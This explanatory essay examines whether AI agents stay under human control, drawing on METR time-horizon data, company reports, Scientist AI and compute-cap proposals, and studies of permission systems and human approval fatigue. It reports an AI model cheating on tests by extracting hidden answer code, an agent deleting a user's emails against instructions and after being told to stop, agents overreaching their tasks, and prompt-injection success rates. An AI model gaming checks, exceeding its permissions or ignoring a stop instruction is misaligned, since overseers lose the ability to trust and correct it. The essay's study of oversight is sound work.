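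Amodei seems to be right about the products. The Indian Express describes Muse as an AI agent, and Wang's own post listed "strong agentic capabilities" among the advances that had made models useful. Wang wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* noted that he didn't say whether Meta was on it. In late October, Altman had discussed swarms of agents in Cheeky Pint's interview *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). According to the published summary, he explained why businesses must adapt as personal agents replace web forms and mobile apps.

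The same evidence counts against Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the companies' products don't differ materially in how far they automate tasks, and he didn't exempt Anthropic's. A week before his post, Anthropic told investors in the documents for its stock market launch that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next", and that Claude already wrote most of the company's code. Amodei grants that people may want limits on this process, but The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where they should be.

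On 30 November, OpenAI proposed a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. OpenAI wants the industry to agree on the limit and raise it as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The thresholds would be based largely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

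OpenAI's limit would restrict an AI system's capability but not its autonomy. A mediocre agent that orders drugs for a hospital with nobody checking might be far below the first threshold, while a model that makes excellent predictions but never acts might be above it. The limit addresses the danger of an incomprehensible superintelligence, but an AI system could stay within it and still not be a tool.

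### Scientist AI

A more direct way to keep AI a tool is to build systems that can't act as agents. The most detailed design comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He and his colleagues set it out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. AI companies are now increasing all three together. The proposed design, called Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system almost entirely to answering questions.

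It has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the available data and weighs how probable each theory is. The other answers questions by combining the theories according to their weights. In symbols, with *T* standing for a theory:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, *T*) × P(*T* | data)

Suppose a water company asks whether a pipe will burst this month. The system assigns a 70% probability to the theory that the pipe is corroding, which implies a 20% chance of a burst, and 30% to the theory that the ground is shifting, which implies a 60% chance. The overall chance of a burst is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 32%. A system that used only the more probable theory would have put it at 20%, and the engineers might have left the pipe alone.

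Scientist AI would also learn from human writing in a different way than an ordinary language model does. An ordinary model can pick up human aims from the text it learns to continue, and can learn to flatter from training on people's ratings. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming that it is true. If a thousand web pages praise a brand of pipe, the system should consider that the manufacturer may have paid for some of them.

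A user of Scientist AI gives up having the work done for them. The system can predict that a pipe will burst, but somebody else has to book the digger and close the road. The paper describes a research programme, so researchers still have to build a working system that predicts as well as the best ordinary models. A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could ask it which command would most probably get the job done, run that command, report the result and ask again. Codex uses the same loop. The design therefore protects people only while whoever holds the system chooses not to build that loop.

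Bengio and his colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guard over ordinary agents. Before an agent closes a valve, for example, the guard estimates the probability that this will cut off a hospital's water, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. A water company would find this much easier to accept because it could keep its agent. But even with a good safety check, the question of who controls the agent would remain.

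### Aguirre's limits on AGI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre would rely on law. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with dangerous technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from combining high levels of all three. He counts narrow systems as tools, such as a highly intelligent program that only predicts protein shapes or an autonomous car that only drives, and wants companies to build more of them.

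He wants governments to forbid systems that combine all three properties, mainly by capping computing power. Developers could use no more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model, and no more than 10²⁰ a second to run one. Systems that came close to the full combination would also carry strict liability, and safer designs would face lighter rules.

Under the proposal, the public would give up any benefits that only a general, autonomous and very capable system can provide, possibly including some cures. The leading companies would give up their main goal. Governments would need to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what those chips are doing, which is an intrusive power even if they use it well. A computing cap is also an imprecise way to limit autonomy, because a developer can give a small model many permissions. The proposal has also become harder to carry out. Aguirre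 wrote of closing the gates before AGI arrived, but in May 2026 Andreessen told Joe Rogan that it already had. If Andreessen was even roughly right, governments would have to take products away from paying customers, which is harder than stopping a company from launching them.

### Why companies build agents anyway

The idea of keeping AI a tool is much older than current AI products. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of a research group trying to make future AI safe. He complained that the group assumed advanced AI would be an agent and neglected the possibility that it could be a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A very advanced AI could work the same way, calculating which action best served some purpose and then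 explaining that action and its likely consequences to a person, who would decide what to do. An agent would make the same calculation but carry out the action itself.

Karnofsky's tool therefore differs from an agent in only one step, carrying out the output, and the companies have added that step. A model still only produces text, as Google Maps produces a route, but the harness, the software around the model, executes the command. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

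Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people to replace tool AIs with agents. His first reason is that agents are worth more because they act. For example, two haulage firms might have equally clever software, but one firm's software suggests new routes for a dispatcher to approve, while the other's redirects forty lorries within a second of a motorway closing. The second firm delivers sooner and pays fewer dispatchers, so the first has to copy it or lose customers.

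Branwen's second reason is less obvious and more damaging to the proposal. He argues that being able to act also makes an AI better at thinking, because it can choose what to look up, which experiment to try and how long to spend on a problem. A coding agent, for example, can run its own program and see immediately whether it works. If Branwen is right, a company that forbids its AI to act will get worse answers as well as slower ones. Scientist AI would have the same problem, since it couldn't do experiments and would have to wait for other people's data.

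The products that companies sell in late 2026 fit his prediction. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all offer agents, though the leaders of two of them spoke up for human control. Altman, who opposes a gradual handover, said that companies would have to reckon with competitive pressure to prevent one, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote, in a post that thezvi quotes, that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it" whatever their original goals.

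Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies that sell agents have a commercial interest in saying the market leaves them no choice. Their sales also don't prove that agents outcompete tools in every market, because the same companies still sell chat assistants and nobody has yet offered customers a Scientist AI of equal quality. Meta's delay suggests that a company can hold a product back for months and survive.

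One answer to Branwen would be a tool that did a job as cheaply as an agent once the cost of mistakes was included. If the haulage firm's agent sends forty lorries to a bridge that can't bear their weight, a dispatcher's salary will seem worth paying, and an insurer might require the firm to employ one. Tools are most likely to match agents on cost where errors are expensive and a few minutes' delay does little harm. They are least likely to do so in writing software, where agents can test their own work and a delay leaves them idle.

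The other answer would be a rule that binds every competitor. Autopilots handle most of a long flight, yet American and European regulators require two pilots on large passenger aircraft, so an airline can't undercut its rivals by flying with one. Aguirre's caps would work this way, and OpenAI wants shared standards partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Any such rule would have to bind Chinese developers too, or American companies would repeat Sacks's argument about falling behind. It would also be harder to enforce than the pilot rule, because an inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit but can't easily tell whether someone who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day has read what the agent is about to do.

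## How long agents work without a person directing them

The claim that AI is "used by people" is easily met if using an agent only means writing the first prompt. The claim is more meaningful the less the agent decides before a person steps in again. METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can finish. People who argue that agents now work alone for long stretches often cite it, but it doesn't measure how long anyone can safely leave an agent alone.

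### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they work as quickly as they can. The length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, according to METR's results tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A person takes about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) and about four hours to train a robust image model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

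An agent then attempts each task six times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a method that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because a task of length *h* has a success probability of 1 / (1 + 1), or one half. The number *b* sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

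A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent works without supervision. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon.

An agent can also run for much longer than its time horizon. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic claimed in late 2025 that Claude could work for more than 30 hours, building an entire workplace chat app with nobody stepping in. METR first estimated the horizons of the two Claude models it added to its chart that autumn and winter at about two hours and about five hours. These figures are compatible because the 30 hours describe how long the agent kept running on one job that Anthropic chose to publicise. An app is also made of many smaller pieces, and METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour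 problems as a thousand-hour task.

### From one hour to a working week

METR's estimates rose quickly between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
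| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | In the range METR calls unreliable |

The first three estimates come from the enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap so much that their order is uncertain. But the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval is more than an hour below the bottom of Opus 4.5's, so the rise over that year is unlikely to be due to chance.

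On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The January estimates predate the correction, so they are only roughly comparable with the later rows.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, so a strong model fails few tasks that would show where its limit is. The human times for long tasks are also less reliable. When METR enlarged the set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Lee reports that David Rein, who works at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy" and insisted that this was not just a formality.

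In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The Decoder reports that estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR trusted none of them. A time horizon is informative only if the model completes tasks as intended. Employers who leave an agent unsupervised make the same assumption, and they are usually less likely than METR to catch cheating.

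On 20 November, METR published newer results from its tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

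The November tests also included work that a program can't easily mark. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that can finish a week of well-specified programming may therefore be a poor choice for deciding what to work on, even if that takes only an hour.

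Some critics think the horizon is very weak evidence of how agents would perform in real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He also points to METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, one of which is that few tasks penalize mistakes. That difference matters a lot for unsupervised agents. If an agent deletes the wrong folder during a test, METR records a failure and starts another run, but a company whose agent makes the same mistake may lose the folder.

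### What a failure rate means for someone who walks away

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs that people hand over without checking the work. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be much shorter. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported.

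To see why 27 minutes is short, suppose that the agent failed at a constant rate, just as a tyre might be equally likely to puncture on every mile of a road. Its chance of getting through a task of *t* minutes would then be 0.5^(*t*/289). Setting that chance to 0.8 gives:

*t* = 289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 93 minutes

The measured figure is less than a third of that. The two horizons also determine the steepness of METR's curve (*b* is about 0.58), so the two patterns can be compared at other task lengths.

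| Time the task takes a person | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |

On the fitted curve, the agent does worse on short tasks than the tyre comparison predicts and better on very long ones. This is probably because failure depends heavily on which task the agent gets, and only partly on how long it works. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

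Keeping each job short therefore protects a user less than she might expect. If she gives this agent ten jobs of 27 minutes each, she should expect two failures, and the chance that all ten succeed is about 11%. Whether she can leave it alone depends on how easy its failures are to notice. She will notice if a program won't start, but a sales report with last year's prices may reach a customer before anyone spots the error. Learning which kinds of job the agent gets right would help her more than limiting how long each job takes.

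Opus 4.5 is old by late 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of the newer Mythos Preview at four hours. A constant failure rate and a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply about five hours, so Mythos Preview seems to fall less far short of that prediction than Opus 4.5 does, although METR's warning about values above 16 hours applies here too. Failing one in five four-hour tasks is a big improvement, but it is still a high failure rate for running a payroll. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because an accurate one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

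### What the AI companies report about their own work

AI companies have begun to publish figures on agents doing real work in their own offices, rather than tasks chosen for a test. The companies that produce these figures also sell the agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report, covers the agents that its research staff use. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each job succeeded, and grouped the jobs by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful jobs in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. The agents were still useful on those jobs, but the results don't show that they could have finished them alone.

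OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration*, estimates that the rate at which agents succeed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Nearly two in three of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person in October. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) repeats this caveat.

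Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded alone on 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to customers. Agents also need close supervision because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

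Naam uses the OpenAI data and a similar chart from Google to argue that METR's horizons badly overstate what agents do at work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from METR's chart give nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

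Part of that gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert who already knows the project might be ten times faster. Dividing nine hours by ten still leaves more than 50 minutes, over three times his figure for OpenAI. The remaining difference may reflect how messy office work is, though both the task lengths and Naam's adjustment are estimates. The company data are probably a better guide than METR's chart for deciding how long to leave an agent alone with a real project.

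OpenAI's researchers leave agents running a great deal anyway. Infobae reports that in October, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. That is about 46 hours a day, or nearly two agents working around the clock. At their busiest times, two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once, which is fewer than the 20 bots each of Andreessen's programmers but still too many for anyone to follow step by step.

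Anthropic's figures are harder for outsiders to check. On the company's own index, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August 2026 and was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and concluded in November that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant. They also found signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing on how much of the company's progress comes from AI.

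Anthropic says Claude also writes most of the company's code. This is weak evidence about supervision, because an engineer could specify every function and read every line without typing any code. The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript code, is better evidence because one engineer supervised about 50 workflows. If all 50 needed her attention on the same day, she would have less than ten minutes for each, enough to read a summary but not to check a large change.

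### Which decisions people still make

In these companies, people still choose the goals. OpenAI writes that its staff set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its records are consistent with this, as very little of the coding agents' output was high-level planning. This supports Andreessen's claim on the looser reading, which only requires a person to start the chain.

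The stricter reading, that every agent's immediate user is a person, is false at OpenAI. The company's counts of agents running at once include subagents, and under Feng and colleagues' definition, a subagent's user is the agent that started it. The researcher who started the first agent may not know that the subagent exists.

People have mostly stopped making the decisions between assigning a task and getting the result. An agent chooses which files to open, what order to do the steps in, what to try after an error and when to report that it has finished. Researchers at OpenAI also seem to ask one another for less help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Asking for less help probably saves everyone time, but a colleague helping with one problem sometimes notices another.

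Even ideas are becoming harder to credit to people alone. OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who handle the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights, according to Infobae. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

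People also decide whether to accept the finished work, but the volume makes this hard to do well. A researcher would need about 46 hours to review one day of her agents' activity at the speed it happened. In practice, she has to rely on a test or a summary, and an agent may have written both.

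## What permissions people give agents and how closely they watch

Reviewing finished work comes too late if the agent has already emailed a customer or spent money. People can step in earlier by restricting what an agent can access, approving its actions one at a time, or watching it and stopping it when something looks wrong. Studies from 2026 found that people often approve actions they never asked for and that many users skip approvals altogether.

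### What an agent needs to book a dinner

At a debate staged by Open to Debate in San Francisco, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, described what an agent needs to arrange a birthday party at a restaurant. It needs the user's contacts to know who the friends are, a calendar to find a free evening, card details for the reservation, and control of the browser to make it. It may also need the group chat to ask which date suits everybody. These permissions are reasonable for the job, but an agent that has them all can read private messages, spend money and write to people in the user's name.

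A coding agent needs different access. To fix a bug in a shop's website, it has to read and change files, run commands to test the change, and often download other people's code. Permission to run commands is the broadest of these, because a command can do almost anything the user's account can, including deleting files unrelated to the website.

Whittaker's main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or message and the agent follows it as though the user had written it. She said that 11% of such attacks had succeeded against an experimental version of Claude that operates the Chrome browser, even with safeguards. Newer products do better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when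 an automated reviewer was checking their actions. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with OpenAI's own reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued that giving agents access is worthwhile. He lets them manage his calendar and monitor his family's finances, and pointed out that only the wealthy could delegate such chores before. He also thought agents could protect privacy, because they don't get bored reading privacy policies. That day, he had used a six-word prompt to get Meta's agent, Muse, to have five large data brokers block his details. Whittaker replied that in most cases the agents "aren't ours", which is a fair point about ownership.

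Chilson's comparison with a personal assistant is a good one, but employers usually limit what an assistant can do. They might give an assistant a company card with a £200 limit and ask for receipts. The dinner agent only needs to pay one restaurant deposit, but its card details would let it pay anyone, up to the user's credit limit. Both debaters wanted more secure systems. Whittaker wanted people to withhold trust until outsiders could verify the software, while Chilson thought developers would learn to improve agents only if people used them.

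### Why a written instruction is not a limit

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) opens with an incident involving an AI safety director at Meta. She gave an open-source agent access to her real inbox and told it to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting her messages anyway and continued after she told it to stop. She presumably knew more about agents than most people who use them.

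Her instruction was text in a prompt, so it made the model more likely to ask for confirmation but didn't make the surrounding software wait for it. An enforced limit works outside the model. If the mail service had let the agent read messages but not delete them, it would have rejected every deletion request, whatever the model's output.

Yan built an enforced limit of this kind, a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses.

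1. When the agent connects to a service, a language model reads the name and description of each tool on offer and labels it by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something.
2. When the agent tries to use a tool, the program looks up the user's rule for that consequence.
3. The program then runs the action, asks the user about it or blocks it.

The labelling is the weak point. Yan simulated a user who had forbidden each kind of action in turn, and the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked. It also blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. This is still much better than just asking the agent not to use them, but Yan doesn't consider it reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

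An agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than its user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners. One of them had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent had permission for all of those changes because its access covered far more than the task required.

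### Three ways to grant permission

Yan compared three designs with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Everyone supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email and a calendar and arranged an airport trip. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went further. For example, the assistant proposed to buy travel insurance for $12, post publicly that the user was travelling, read recent bank transactions and permanently delete an old timesheet.

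With per-action approval, participants allowed or refused each of the 18 actions. With automated review, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. In the third group, before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Average requests per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
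|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set beforehand | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The gap between rules and automated review was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rules group later than everyone else, but excluding them gave a similar result.

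The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make those decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two of the assistant's intrusions without blocking any of the work it was supposed to do, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known that in advance, and a flat ban might reasonably have seemed too strict.

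The automated reviewer sent ten actions to participants for approval, including all seven cases of overreach. The other three were actions that the user's tasks required. Participants let those three go ahead, but they also approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking all ten automatically would have prevented the overreach, but it would also have stopped the three required actions.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group that judged every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and someone who accepts a useful offer hasn't lost control. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. In the rules group, participants received 56 requests for actions they had said before the task that an assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds, but the money and messages weren't real, and participants earned $10 for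 about 11 minutes' work, so some probably clicked faster than they would have with their own bank account.

All three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. A user's feeling of control is therefore weak evidence that people control AI.

Agents on sale in 2026 tended to ask users to approve each action or to rely on automated review. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They looked for systems that require little effort from the user, state rules with formal precision, and enforce them predictably without relying on an AI model's judgement. None of the 21 proposals did all three, and the commercial agents did worse. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between constant requests and an AI reviewer that they could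 barely see or adjust.

Some of the settings were misleading. When Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. A user who believed that label would have been wrong about who was making the decisions. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to take back a session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode operated a remote browser for which they couldn't set any permissions. An unsent draft does little harm, and the companies may have changed these products since early June.

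### Why people stop reading the requests

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time.

One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that careful approval defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work, so they decided to read none of it and only test whether it ran. People still pay attention when a request looks dangerous. In the survey, 77% said they took more care over requests to write files, delete them or gain higher privileges.

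These answers are self-reported, and practitioners who volunteer for a survey about permissions probably care about them more than most. Anthropic, which has records of what users do, reports that they approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. That is weak evidence of inattention, because if only one command in a hundred is harmful, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99%. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. A plan tells them what the agent intends to do, and they see far fewer plans than commands.

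An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding session and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six commands that the automated reviewer would have allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total caught to 943.

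Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach when they judged every action, which is far better than the testers' 13.6%. But they made only 18 decisions, and each request described the action in plain language. The testers were reading commands in the middle of a technical job, in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. People may be more careful with their own files, so 13.6% is probably too low for real work. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because someone using an agent all day will see many more than 50 requests.

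Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own settings, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

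Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer automated review. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced it as an option, says that with per-action approval "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". On 14 August 2026 automated review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, and in October the company announced that it would soon be the default in most Claude apps. The testers' results suggest that this change should make users safer. Automated review is certainly better than no review, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions had been starting with permission checks turned off.

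Letting software approve an agent's commands also moves control from the user to the developer. A user can apply her own knowledge of what the files are for, whereas the software's decision depends on a model that Anthropic trained and rules that are mostly Anthropic's. Users can still add prohibitions or switch back to manual approval. People still control the agent in a sense, but most of them work for the company that makes it. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

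### Whether experienced users watch more closely

In February 2026, before this change, the company had given a more reassuring account of what users were doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

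Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed how they supervise agents, no longer reviewing every step but staying ready to intervene. In its view, the higher interruption rate is a sign of "active monitoring", and users can control an agent well without approving each step.

The figures would look much the same if users had not become any more watchful. Someone who approves each command can refuse the ones she objects to, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she lets commands run automatically, interrupting becomes her main way to object, so she would interrupt more often even if she noticed no more mistakes than before. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action.

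The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which is clearly supervision. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Someone who stops a slow agent is present but may not have been checking its work. These percentages cover all users, so they can't show whether experienced users interrupt for better reasons.

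Among the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Some must have given both answers, since the figures add up to more than 100%. They may well watch an agent closely when it works with a customer database and ignore it while it writes tests.

Anthropic's reading is most convincing for short jobs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a user can easily follow. The reading is less convincing for the longest turns, and by early January one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. To confirm Anthropic's reading, researchers would need to know how many serious mistakes happened without anyone interrupting. An interruption rate of 9% is excellent if those were the turns that needed interrupting, but poor if the agent went wrong in a third of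 all turns.

People also seem to oversee agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its business customers had built, and found some human involvement in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic treats these numbers as upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, though that is still 8,000 in every million.

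### Half a minute for each bot

Andreessen's programmers can give each of their 20 bots 30 seconds in every ten minutes. A developer in charge of a thousand bots could give each one about 29 seconds in an eight-hour day.

How much a person could check in that time depends on how fast the bots work. Suppose each bot takes one action every ten seconds, the pace the interviewee complained about. Suppose also that the supervisor needs about eight seconds to check each action, since Yan's participants needed 142 seconds for 18 decisions.

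| | 20 bots, checked every ten minutes | 1,000 bots, checked once in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each bot | 30 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Actions since the last check | 60 | 2,880 |
| Actions the supervisor can judge | About 4 | About 4 |
| Share of all actions judged | About 6% | About 0.13% |

If the bots acted only once a minute, the shares would rise to 38% and 0.8%. But eight seconds is a generous assumption, because Yan's participants read short descriptions in everyday English. A programmer who has to understand a change to a payment system will need minutes. The table also leaves out the time needed to remember what each bot was supposed to do.

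Defenders of the tool claim can reply that no manager reads everything. The head of a call centre listens to a few calls a week and still runs the place. Sampling does work for faults that keep recurring. If a supervisor checks a random fraction *f* of all actions, and a fault occurs *n* times, the chance of coming across it at least once is:

P(found) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a thousand bots and *f* at 0.13%, the supervisor has about a 47% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 500 times in a day, and about a 92% chance if it occurs 2,000 times. A call centre manager could therefore expect to discover fairly soon that the bots were quoting the wrong price. But a mistake that happens only once, such as deleting the customer records, has a 0.13% chance of appearing in the sample, and the supervisor would see it only after the records were gone. These figures also assume that she recognises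 every fault she sees. If she recognised only 13.6% of them, the rate at which the testers refused dangerous commands, her chance of catching the fault that occurs 500 times would fall from 47% to about 8%.

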